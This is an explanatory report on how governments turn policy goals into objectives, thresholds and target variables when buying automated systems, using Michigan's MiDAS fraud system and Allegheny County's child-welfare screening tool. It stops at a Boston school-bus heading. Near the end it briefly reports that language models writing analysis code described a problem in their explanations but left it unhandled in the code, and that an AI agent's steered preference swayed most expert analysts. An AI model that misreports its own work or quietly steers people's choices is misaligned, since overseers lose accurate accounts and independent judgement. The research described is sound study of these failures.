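# Specifying objectives and trade-offs when governments buy AI

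## How a policy goal becomes a number in a system the state buys

Governments buy artificial intelligence and older kinds of automated decision software for tasks such as checking benefit claims, planning school bus routes and searching police photographs for a face. Such a purchase begins with a policy goal, usually a loose one such as reducing fraud or keeping children safe. Software cannot work from a goal in that form, so somebody has to decide what the system will count or predict, how much worse one kind of mistake is than another, what the system must never do, and what the supplier must deliver to be paid. The word *objective* here means what a system is supposed to achieve, whether that is stated in a policy, a contract or the system's code. Those statements can differ considerably, and Michigan's system for finding unemployment fraud is a well-documented case.

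### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went live at the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency in October 2013. The agency had come out of the recession in financial trouble, and *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that it owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. The state's Auditor General had also found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. According to Carr, the state wanted greater efficiency, less fraud and more revenue. Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017) lists blander aims, including better customer service, more accurate data and stronger privacy. A 2023 federal appeals court opinion in one of the later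 lawsuits, available on FindLaw, describes an aim closer to what the programmers built: the agency wanted the software to decide as many parts of the claims process as possible by itself.

The state bought most of this from outside suppliers. It hired CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, to help draft the request for proposals and then to manage the project. In August 2011 the state signed a contract with FAST Enterprises, a software company, to adapt an off-the-shelf product. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* puts the cost at $47 million. The *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan gives the fullest account of how the software treated a claim. The court issued it in December 2020, in a suit that five claimants brought against the suppliers and several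 officials.

MiDAS ran on "logic trees" supplied by the agency, which were hand-written rules that led from one answer to the next until they reached a decision. It contained no learned model. The software compared what employers and claimants had reported and, when the two conflicted, sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant failed to answer within 10 days (14 for those who used paper mail), the software recorded that she had knowingly and intentionally deceived the agency. It did the same if she answered but ticked certain multiple-choice options, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information. The software then sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that sum. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it began collecting the money, first from tax refunds and then from wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first-named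 plaintiff, stopped drawing benefits in June 2013 and did not respond to a questionnaire that appeared in her online account in May 2014. A year later, the agency demanded $7,095 from her, and a penalty of $28,380.

Under another rule, the agency spread each quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, because employers reported wages by the quarter while people claimed benefits by the week. If a worker earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter, her employer would report $6,500. That averages $500 a week over 13 weeks, so she would appear to have worked during the weeks she claimed. CSG had recommended averaging where the employer did not reply and the claimant gave no credible figures. The US Department of Labor later disallowed averaging as proof that someone had worked. Averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in one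 large batch of fraud findings, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

The error rate usually quoted for MiDAS, 93%, comes from an early state review of some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) made widely known. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), staff in the completed review re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. They reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. The lower figure is only weak evidence that investigators helped, because the two groups of cases may already have differed and staff who made fraud findings used the same logic trees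 as the software. In most of the reversed cases, the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone.

A finding of fraud meant that the claimant had deceived the agency on purpose, but as the District Court noted, MiDAS had no programming to determine intent. The software could find a discrepancy, and the agency treated the discrepancy as fraud if the claimant didn't respond. Nothing in the logic trees represented the goal of leaving honest people alone.

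CSG had suggested that an examiner review each decision the software recommended. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had advised against the fraud decision trees and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became director in April 2014, testified that apart from occasional minor problems the system "did what we thought it was to do". She had the automatic fraud decisions switched off around August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often.

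Michigan law now forbids fraud findings based only on a discrepancy identified by a computer. In January 2024, a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 claimants. In November 2026, the state's unemployment agency launched a new benefits platform, MiUI. The agency's leaders want to automate standard procedures and give staff more time for complex claims, according to *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026).

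### Where an objective enters a purchase

Purchasing rules vary between countries and agencies, but the sequence is much the same everywhere. Before the award, officials decide what they need, write a solicitation (the document in which a public body describes what it wants to buy and invites offers) and choose how to score the offers. At the award, they sign a contract that fixes the price, deliverables and conditions. After the award, the supplier configures and tests the system, staff begin to use it, and officials can still change settings or switch parts of it off. In Michigan, CSG worked on the solicitation, and FAST's contract committed it to configuring almost every aspect of MiDAS. The agency gave FAST the logic trees to code under that contract, so an official who read only the solicitation and the contract could have missed the rule that caused most of the harm.

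An objective can enter at any of these points:

| Where the objective is set | What it settles | Usual stage |
|---|---|---|
| Target variable | The recorded outcome that a model learns to predict | Before award |
| Weights | How much one goal counts against another | Before award, or during design |
| Constraints | Limits the system must respect however well it does on its goals | Before award, or during design |
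| Operating threshold | The score above which the system raises an alert, returns a match or recommends action | After award, often as a default setting |
| Performance standard | The measure by which the buyer judges the supplier's work | Award |
| Payment terms | What the supplier earns money for | Award |
| Terms of use | What the buyer may and may not do with the product | Award, sometimes reopened later |

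A weight is a number in an *objective function*, the formula whose value a system is built to maximise or minimise. If a city tells a scheduling program to minimise cost plus three times the number of late buses, the three is a weight. A constraint differs from a weight because no gain elsewhere can justify breaking it. A *disallowed outcome* is a result that policy forbids whatever the consequences of allowing it. Terms of use matter most with a *general-purpose model*, an AI model, such as a large language model, that companies sell for many uses. The buyer has little say over how the developer trained it, and much of the bargaining is over what each side permits.

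The cases below follow the order of the table, from a child-welfare model's target variable in Allegheny County to the terms on which the US government uses language models. Two defence systems come near the end. Engineers wrote the objective as classification rules in one and as a reward in the other.

### Errors, and where to set the threshold

Suppose, in an invented example simpler than any real purchase, that a benefits agency buys a model to flag claims for human review. The model estimates the probability that each claim is improper, and claims above the operating threshold go to a reviewer. A *false positive* is an alert or match where there was nothing to find, which here is a proper claim sent to a reviewer. A *false negative* is a real case that the system missed, which here is an improper claim that the agency pays without review. *Precision* is the share of flagged claims that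 are improper, and *recall* is the share of all improper claims that the model flags.

If reviewers reversed 85% of MiDAS's computer-only findings, precision in that group was about 15%. Recall can't be calculated from the same review, because the reviewers looked only at claimants whom the system had accused. The 85% also isn't the chance that an honest claimant would be accused, which is the number of false accusations divided by the number of all honest claimants, a far larger group than the one reviewed.

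Now for the threshold. Write *p* for the probability that a claim is improper, C_FP for the cost of a false positive and C_FN for the cost of a false negative. If the agency leaves the claim alone, it loses C_FN whenever the claim was improper, which on average comes to *p* × C_FN. If it sends the claim to review, it wastes C_FP whenever the claim was proper, on average (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Review is the cheaper choice when

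(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < *p* × (C_FP + C_FN), and so the rule is to review when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a missed improper claim costs the agency $1,000 and a needless review costs $100 in staff time. The threshold for review is then 100/1,100, or about 9%. At that threshold the agency is right, on its own figures, to review a group of claims of which ten in eleven are proper. But a review can also harm the claimant, who may wait weeks for money and fall behind on the rent. If the agency counts that harm at $400, a needless review costs $500 and the threshold rises to 500/1,500, or about 33%, with no change to the model or the data.

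Suppose the model scores 10,000 claims. It gives 8,000 of them a 2% probability of being improper, 1,500 a 20% probability, and 500 a 60% probability. If those probabilities are accurate, 760 of the claims are improper.

| | Threshold 9% | Threshold 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed | 2,000 | 500 |
| Improper claims caught | 600 | 300 |
| False positives | 1,400 | 200 |
| False negatives | 160 | 460 |
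| Precision | 30% | 60% |
| Recall | 79% | 39% |

If the calculation counts only staff time, errors cost $300,000 at the lower threshold and $480,000 at the higher one. If it also counts the harm to claimants, they cost $860,000 and $560,000, so the higher threshold is cheaper. It spares 1,200 people a needless review but lets through 300 more improper claims than the lower one would.

The rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate, so that about 20 in 100 claims scored at 20% are improper, and that the costs are roughly the same from claim to claim. It also assumes that there are enough reviewers. If an agency can handle only 500 claims a month, staffing will determine the threshold whatever the formula gives. The $400 is the least certain figure. No dataset contains it, so somebody has to make a judgement and should write it down, much as the US National Security Commission on Artificial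 Intelligence later advised agencies to do with trade-offs in general.

An agency that leaves the harm of a false accusation out of the formula has in effect set it to zero. One can also use the formula in reverse to find the value that a practice implies. Accusing everyone in a group of whom 15% are guilty reduces total harm only if a false accusation does less than 0.15/0.85, or about 18%, of the damage of a missed fraud. Because penalties could reach four times the overpayment, few officials would want to defend that ratio in writing. Michigan's officials didn't have to, because the state's logic trees included no probabilities or estimates of harm.

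### When the system measures something else

The formula assumes that *p* is the probability that a claim is actually improper. But a model learns from records, and in the invented agency's records "improper" would mean that a past reviewer had ruled against the claim. Claims nobody reviewed have no ruling, and past reviewers may have been harsher on some claimants than others. The reviewer's ruling is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters.

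The best-known study of a proxy going wrong, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019), examined a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes of extra care. The goal was to find the people with the greatest health needs. The target variable was the cost of each patient's care, which insurers record and which tends to be higher for sicker people. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had a harder time getting care, so the model gave them lower scores.

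Black patients at the score that automatically qualified them for the programme had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients at the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing this gap would raise the Black share of automatically qualified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The model predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so a buyer who tested only its cost predictions would have found no problem. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, the excess of illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

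A proxy can also fail because its designers had one sort of person in mind. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, describe a 2002 case in which the US Department of Agriculture used a system that searched food-stamp card records for signs of fraud. Based on its output, the department barred several grocery stores, which served mainly East African Muslim families, from taking food stamps. The suspicious signs included large purchases minutes apart and totals in whole dollars. A reporter found ordinary explanations. Women without cars shopped together and bought a lot on each trip, and customers ordered halal meat by the dollar, not by the pound. Mulligan and Bamberger point out that someone had chosen to fit one model to all shoppers, when separate models for different groups were possible.

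Using a proxy as a target can also make it a worse measure. This is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Sometimes people adjust their behaviour to the measure, as a dishonest shopkeeper would if he learned that whole-dollar bills attract attention. Sometimes the organisation changes how it produces the number. Michigan's count of fraud findings looks like an example of the second. CSG had advised the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud, and to remove some of the questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as that the overpayment was a mistake. Michigan Public (2016) reported that fraud findings rose sharply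 once MiDAS was running, and the Auditor General found that only 8% of those appealed were upheld. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the 8% figure overstates the problem, but by then the count was a poor measure of how much fraud there was.

### Design choices as policy

Mulligan and Bamberger, who teach at the University of California, Berkeley, start from the idea that a threshold or target variable that determines who faces an investigation functions as a regulation. In machine learning, they write, the choices that matter are what the system optimises, which target variable and kind of model it uses, what data it learns from, and how staff are to treat its output. US agencies that make policy by regulation generally have to publish a draft, take comments and give reasons that a court can examine. Most of these requirements don't apply to purchases. The federal Administrative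 Procedure Act exempts contracts from the notice-and-comment rules, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge an award. Officials with what Mulligan and Bamberger call a "procurement mindset" look at price and fair competition but don't examine the policy built into the product.

Two of Mulligan and Bamberger's examples show how a government can adopt a policy choice unnoticed when it buys software. Amazon sold police a face-matching service, Rekognition, with a default confidence threshold of 80%, though its documentation recommended 99% for many police uses. When researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union used the default, the service wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to people in a database of arrests. A police force that never changes the setting has still accepted a particular balance of false positives and false negatives, and Mulligan and Bamberger argue that such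 choices "do not have answers in data". The other example is software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. No record shows who reoffends, only who is arrested again, which depends partly on where the police patrol. Wisconsin used such a tool in sentencing, and its courts could not establish how the software took gender into account.

Mulligan and Bamberger rely on Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman's *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018) for evidence that this is common. Brauneis and Goodman sent open-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Most had no record of what problem the model was supposed to address or how anyone would measure success. The responses are incomplete evidence, because some agencies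 refused on grounds of trade secrecy and officials may have discussed things that they never wrote down. Still, without a record, neither a court nor a later official can check the choice.

MiDAS fits only part of this argument. Mulligan and Bamberger worry most about vendors making policy that the agency does not understand. In Michigan the agency had exclusive control of the logic trees, according to its own witness, and FAST coded what it received. But the agency did not have to justify the rules to outsiders before applying them. The debate over the rules came two years late, in September 2015, when an official at the US Department of Labor wrote to Moffet-Massey that a finding of fraud needs a complete investigation and cannot come from an automated system. She replied that her staff had spent countless hours in the manuals without finding any such limit.

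Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to have that kind of exchange beforehand. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*, agencies would have to justify a system's goals, target variable and modelling framework. They would publish impact assessments that set out the policy choices for experts and the public to debate. They would also buy systems with "contestable design", which expose their inputs and assumptions so that staff can question them during use.

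The obvious objection is that these requirements take time and money. Mulligan and Bamberger themselves call federal purchasing "notoriously burdensome and slow", and their proposals would add to the burden. Comment periods and impact assessments could delay a system by months, and litigants could challenge every written reason. A small county may have nobody who can write the assessment. Delay also harms claimants, who have to put up with whatever the agency is already using (in Michigan, a 30-year-old mainframe). Agencies could also avoid the requirements by describing their systems as internal, as the Internal Revenue Service did when it classed its predictive modelling as internal enforcement policy that needed no public feedback.

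Several of their proposals would limit the burden. The full process would apply only to systems that make policy towards the public. To identify these, they borrow two tests from administrative law, asking whether the system limits the agency's future discretion and whether legal consequences follow. MiDAS would need the full process, but software that only keeps an office's records in order would not. Agencies would draw on standard guidance and shared teams of technical experts, so a small office would not have to build its own. But one of the two federal teams they held up as models, 18F, closed in March 2025. They also have a precedent in the Department of Agriculture, which voluntarily took public comment on rules about grants, benefits and contracts for 42 years, until it gave up the practice in 2013.

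Michigan set out to refund more than $20.8 million and later settled for another $20 million. Together, these come close to the $47 million price of the system, before counting legal fees or the claimants' own losses. A few months of argument beforehand would have cost little by comparison, but it is hard to say whether it would have worked. The agency had already heard objections from Geskey and a proposal for human review from its own consultant, and it went ahead.

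## Allegheny County: choosing what a child-welfare model predicts

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, took many of the steps that Michigan skipped. In August 2016, after an ethical review and public meetings, its child-welfare agency began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a predictive model that helps hotline staff decide which reports about children to investigate. The agency later published its methods and paid outsiders to evaluate the results. The hardest part of designing the model was choosing the target variable, because no record shows how much danger a child is in.

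### How the county bought the tool

In 2014 the county's Department of Human Services, with support from a local foundation, invited proposals for "decision support tools and predictive analytics". *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017) lists the solicitation's three goals: efficient and consistent decisions based on the county's own data, public resources directed fairly to its most vulnerable clients, and better health, safety and well-being for residents. None of these goals is specific to child welfare, and none specifies an outcome that a model could predict.

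The county received 16 proposals and signed a nine-month contract for $500,000 on September 1, 2014, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Award Details*. The winners were university researchers from New Zealand and the United States, led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. They had proposed a model for decisions about reports of abuse and neglect. In mid-2015, about when the original nine months ran out, the project finally settled on using the model when a call reaches the hotline. A bidder therefore supplied the general objective, and the project chose the target variable after the award.

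### What happens when someone calls

The county must investigate every report of abuse or severe neglect. These made up 17% of reports in 2015. For the rest, which mostly allege less severe neglect, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to investigate or screen the report out. They screened out 52% of these discretionary reports between April 2010 and May 2016.

Screeners could already look up a family's history in the county's data warehouse, which holds records from the jail, juvenile probation, mental health services and other agencies. But they had little guidance on how to use these records, and the county couldn't tell whether they had looked, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool.

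Now the screener takes down the allegation, reviews the history and runs the tool, which is a learned model. The researchers tested more than 800 variables and kept 112 for the first version, a regression that multiplies each variable by a coefficient and adds up the results. The tool scores every child in the household, but the screener sees a single result for the whole report, usually a number from 1 to 20. The screener and supervisor still make the decision, and the staff who investigate never see the score.

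### Why the model predicts removal from home

A screener would like to know whether a child will come to harm if the county does nothing, but Vaithianathan's team found no record of this. Deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment are unambiguous, but between April 2010 and February 2015 there were only 21 such cases more than 50 days after a call about the child, far too few to train a model. Staff had screened out 10 of the 21 calls. Official findings of maltreatment were no better, because they had no very meaningful definition for discretionary reports. Much abuse also goes unreported.

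The team settled on two proxies, each with its own model:

- For children whose reports staff had screened out, the target variable was a new report within two years. This happened to 53% of them.
- For children whose cases staff had investigated, it was removal from home and placement in foster care within two years. This happened to 13%.

The reasoning was that staff were right to screen out a child whom nobody reported again, and right to investigate a child who was later removed. But both outcomes depend on how people respond to a family. Someone, such as a neighbour or teacher, has to make a new report, and a removal requires a caseworker to see enough danger to ask for it and a judge to agree. If caseworkers were quicker to seek removal from poor families than from richer ones in the same circumstances, the model would learn to give poor families higher scores, and testing how well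 it predicted removals would not reveal the problem.

The developers knew that past decisions shaped their data, so they trained each model only on children who had received the same screening decision, to keep it from simply learning to imitate the screeners. This helped, but the removal model learned only from children whom past screeners had chosen to investigate, even though the county uses it to score everyone.

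At the end of 2018 the county dropped the model that predicted new reports. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons. High scores could come from custody disputes in which relatives called repeatedly. Racial disproportion was greatest at the reporting stage, so a model that predicted reports overrepresented Black children. Screeners found that many high-scoring cases did not seem to need an investigation. The scores also added nothing to the removal model when the team compared them with hospital injury records.

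These are good reasons, but the change also removed the model that estimated what happens when the county leaves a family alone. The remaining model estimates the chance of a removal if the county investigates, and that chance alone doesn't determine whether the county should investigate.

The county also describes the target inconsistently. In a brief on predictive algorithms, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) accurately described it as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. On its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the department calls the score an estimate of "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". Estimating that likelihood is the goal, but a parent who read only the web page would not learn that the score is a forecast of what a court will do.

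### The score bands and the default

The scores are ranks. The developers sorted the children in their data by predicted probability of removal and split the list into 20 equal groups, so a score of 20 means the top 5%, not that removal is likely. In *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit of the tool for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Gerchick and colleagues point out that fewer than half of the children with the top score are later removed.

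The first version sorted reports into four bands. Vaithianathan and colleagues calculated in 2017 how past reports would have fallen into them:

| Band | Share of reports | Removed within two years | Already investigated by staff | Black children | Deaths and near-deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 1.8% | 24% | 19% | 7 |
| Medium | 28% | 4.4% | 36% | 33% | 19 |
| High | 27% | 8.9% | 49% | 41% | 37 |
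| Mandatory investigation | 24% | 22.3% | 75% | 51% | 60 |

An investigation was the default in the top band, though a supervisor could override it. The developers set the threshold for this band to capture as many deaths and near-deaths as possible, because those cases were the county leadership's greatest priority. The band captured 60 of 123, or 49%. But the threshold was fitted mainly to families in which a death or near-death had already occurred, since most of the 123 incidents happened before the report or at about the same time. Only 18 incidents came more than 50 days after the report, when an investigation might have prevented them, and half of those 18 cases scored 15 or higher.

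The threshold also implies a judgement about how much harm each kind of error does. If an investigation counts as justified only when the child is later removed, about 78% of the investigations in the top band would be false positives. By the formula in the previous section, investigating the whole band reduces total harm only if a needless investigation does less than 0.223/0.777, or about 29%, of the harm of missing a child whom a court would later remove. This figure is rough because an investigation can help a family without ending in removal.

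Since the second version, the county has used two protocols in place of the four bands:

| Protocol | Rule in 2019 | Default | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | Any score above 17, and a child aged 16 or under | Investigate, unless a supervisor overrides in writing | 24% |
| Low-risk | All scores below 11, and all children at least 12 | Screen out, but staff may investigate without approval | 4% |
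| Neither | Everything else | None, and the screener sees the score | 72% |

The county later extended the low-risk protocol to scores of up to 12 and children as young as 7.

These rules contain several policy choices. One is that a supervisor has to justify in writing leaving a high-scoring family alone, but nobody has to justify investigating a low-scoring one. Through this requirement, the county has in effect made a value judgement, which many people would share, that missing a child in danger is worse than investigating a family unnecessarily.

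Another choice is to let the highest-scoring child determine the household's result. The ACLU researchers imagine a report about a five-year-old who scores 5, with a 10-year-old sibling who scores 10 and a 15-year-old sibling who scores 18. The 15-year-old's score puts the family into the high-risk protocol. The county can answer that its staff had to assess every child in a household long before the tool existed, but a larger family still has more chances of a high score.

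The developers were more open about the choice of whether to use race, and reported what the county would gain and lose by leaving it out. They built one version of the model with race as a predictor and one without. Both put 49% of the deaths and near-deaths in the top band, and the version with race was slightly better at separating children who would be removed from those who wouldn't. But with race included, the proportion of Black children in the top band was 3.76 times that in the low band, compared with 2.66 times without it. The developers recommended leaving race out, but warned that variables such as criminal history would still carry some of the same information.

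### What the evaluations found

The county commissioned an ethical review from Tim Dare of the University of Auckland and Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley. They found the tool ethically appropriate, largely because it was more accurate than the alternatives. The county calls their review independent, but the developers' 2017 report lists both reviewers as members of the consortium that bid for the contract.

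Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, examined eight official documents about the tool. They found that Dare and Gambrill had treated accuracy as the ethical question in their review, without asking whether signs of poverty should count as signs of danger to a child. The county reported six project meetings with the community, but Pandey and Saxena found no affected families among the participants it named, who were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. The documents may not show everyone who spoke at the meetings, but if a parent did object to the target variable, later officials have no record of it to consult.

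Under a separate solicitation, the county hired two outside evaluators. Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm, examined how staff used the tool. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University studied its effects on accuracy, workload, racial disparities and consistency. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) published a summary of a second phase of the Stanford study.

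Other researchers have studied what screeners do when they disagree with the score. For a time, a technical glitch caused the tool to display some wrong scores, which let De-Arteaga and colleagues study how screeners responded to errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they found that screeners' decisions moved closer to the scores after the tool's launch, but that screeners were less likely to follow a score that was wrong. According to research summarised in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), screeners received minimal information about how the tool worked and made a collaborative game of figuring it out.

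Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that if screeners had always followed the tool's scores, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for White children. The actual gap, with screeners making the decisions, was 9 points. Some screeners told the researchers that they disregarded a high score when they thought it mainly reflected a family's poverty.

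The developers reply that nobody meant the tool to run without people, so the comparison is "purely theoretical". Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared decisions before and after the launch, using 79,725 discretionary reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving White children. The tool cut that gap by 3.3 points. Among otherwise similar reports with the same risk score, the gap was 6.4 points, and the tool cut it by 3.1. The effect was largest among high-scoring reports, where investigation was usually the default. The overall gap widened again in later years, but the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted.

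The researchers also looked at removals within three months, using the reports that the county must always investigate as a control group. Relative to this group, the racial gap in removals fell by 1.7 percentage points, or about half, though the estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Screeners using the tool produced a smaller racial gap than either the tool would have produced alone or screeners had produced without it. Anyone deciding whether to keep the tool needs the before-and-after comparison, while the comparison with the tool alone matters to anyone considering making the default harder to override.

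Rittenhouse and colleagues also found fewer errors of both kinds. The share of reports that staff screened out and that were followed by a removal within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for White children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. Investigations that substantiated no allegation became 18% less common for each group. These results are encouraging, but the problem with the model's target also affects them, because they rely on removal, which the model predicts, and on substantiation, which the developers rejected in 2017 because it meant so little for these reports.

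The ACLU team analysed the model using training data and coefficients that the county supplied. Under the household rule, 33% of Black households in the data would have been labelled high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. The team then retrained the model without some of its more contentious inputs. It measured accuracy as the developers had, by the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was later removed above one who was not. Without juvenile probation records, this fell from 0.739 to 0.737. It fell by the same amount without the variables that record whether a person has *ever* been in jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain benefits, which a family cannot change. The county could have left out either set of inputs with little loss of accuracy, so using them was a policy choice.

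Dropping the "ever" variables, however, would have removed only a small part of the disparity. In reports that named five or more people, the high-risk protocol covered 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others, a gap of 17.4 points. Without those variables, the gap was 15.6 points. A county that wanted a much smaller gap would have to consider changing the household rule, the threshold or the target.

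The county did not respond to the ACLU team's two requests for comment in early 2023. A spokesman later declined to answer the Associated Press's detailed questions about the critiques and a federal investigation of the tool, the agency reported in 2023. The county's general defence is that the score supports professional judgement and does not replace it. As of October 2026 the county still described the tool as in use, and it has advised other jurisdictions that are considering one. Largely the same researchers have built similar tools for Douglas County, Colorado, and Los Angeles County.

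### Testing whether the target is the right one

One way to check a model that predicts a proxy is to see whether it also predicts something closer to the real goal. The developers matched their data with records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. The results of the 2017 analysis were roughly what one would hope for. Children who had scored 20 were 17 times as likely as those who had scored 1 to have gone to the hospital after a physical assault, but only 1.4 times as likely to have gone after an accidental fall.

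In 2019, Vaithianathan and colleagues added a placebo test. A score that measures danger at home should not predict cancer, and across all children, its link with cancer was too weak to distinguish from chance. They concluded that the tool was identifying only children at risk of abuse-related injuries. But in their figures for children who were not Black, those with a high-risk report had 1.60 times the odds of a later hospital visit for an abusive injury and 1.68 times the odds of one for cancer. The cancer result may be a fluke, since it is one of many comparisons. It could also mean that the score partly reflects how much contact a family has with public services and hospitals.

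Amanda Coston, a statistician at Berkeley, has turned this kind of check into a formal test. The method in Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, requires the evaluator to name one or more acceptable proxies for the goal, Y₁ to Yₘ, and an impermissible outcome Z that the model should not be predicting, such as race. A loss function L measures how far the model's predictions *f* are from what happened. The model passes if its expected loss is greater for the impermissible outcome than for every acceptable one:

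E[L(Z, *f*)] > E[L(Yⱼ, *f*)] for every *j*

The method first recalibrates the predictions to each outcome, so that the result does not depend on one outcome being more common than another. A model passes only if the data clearly support the inequality, but failing does not prove that the model is predicting the wrong thing. Coston tried the test on university admissions. The test showed that the model predicted acceptable outcomes better than it predicted gender, but could not show the same for race. She used a second example, from criminal justice, to show the method's limits.

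In Allegheny, the test could treat removals and abuse-related injuries as the acceptable outcomes and a family's heavy use of public services as the impermissible one, a concern Coston raises about child-welfare models. Passing would rule out a crude failure. But the test assumes the acceptable proxies are valid, so it can't show whether removal is a fair measure of danger.

It also leaves open the problem that past decisions affected the recorded outcomes, which *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) states precisely. Let X be the facts known about a child, Y the recorded outcome, T equal 1 if the county investigated and 0 if it did not, and Y(0) the outcome the child would have had without an investigation. The screener needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome if the county does not investigate. A model trained on all the children estimates E[Y | X], which includes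 the outcomes of children whom an investigation helped. If a caseworker's visit solved a family's problems, the records show a good outcome, and the model learns to predict that similar families are low-risk and can be left alone.

The remedy is to train only on the children who were left alone, because under certain assumptions

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

This method assumes that some children with every value of X were left alone. It also assumes that, among children with the same X, the screeners' decisions were unrelated to how a child would fare. The second assumption is doubtful on a hotline, because screeners hear things from callers that never reach a database. Allegheny's first version did not even include the allegation among its variables. Still, the model of new reports that the county dropped in 2018 used this method and was trained on children who were left alone, while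 the removal model it kept was trained on children who were not.

Zhang and Coston wanted to know whether large language models, which analysts increasingly use to write such code, would notice the problem. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of a prediction task, a data dictionary and ten rows of data. Without any hint, this is how often the code dealt with past decisions correctly:

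| Setting | Six models tested in August 2026 | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% |

In 57% of their child-welfare answers, the newer models mentioned the problem in the explanation but didn't account for it in the code. When the prompt spelled out the target, the key assumption and the procedure, 99–100% of answers were correct. The newer models nearly always answered correctly when the prompt described just the intervention and what the predictions were for. An agency that writes down the decision it wants to inform is therefore much more likely to get a suitable model than one that only hands over its data. Analysts may not catch the mistake. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly told to favour.

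In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang and colleagues object more broadly to any system that bases decisions about people on predictions of what will happen to them. They argue that accurate predictions often fail to produce good decisions, partly because the outcome that matters is hard to measure, and that developers should have to justify such systems before anyone uses them. On this view, even a perfect forecast of removals would not be enough to decide which families to investigate, because it wouldn't show which ones an investigation would help.

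Defenders of the Allegheny tool answer that somebody has to screen the calls, and that the alternatives are worse. Vaithianathan's team compared the model with a simple rule that flagged any report involving someone who had appeared in at least two other reports over the past year. The rule flagged 21% of reports, and 15% of the children in them were later removed. When the model chose the same number of reports, 27% of the children in them were later removed. The model therefore predicts removals better than the rule does, but Wang and colleagues could accept this and still hold their position.

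Evidence that such a score can protect children has to come from an outcome the agency does not control. Grimon and Mills (2022), whose work Rittenhouse and colleagues describe, randomized workers' access to a risk score in another child-protection system. Fewer children went to hospital with injuries when workers could see the score. That system had no default investigations, and only 4% of the children involved with it were Black, so the result supports showing workers a score more than it supports Allegheny's high-risk protocol.

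## Boston: weighing cost, sleep and equity in school bus schedules

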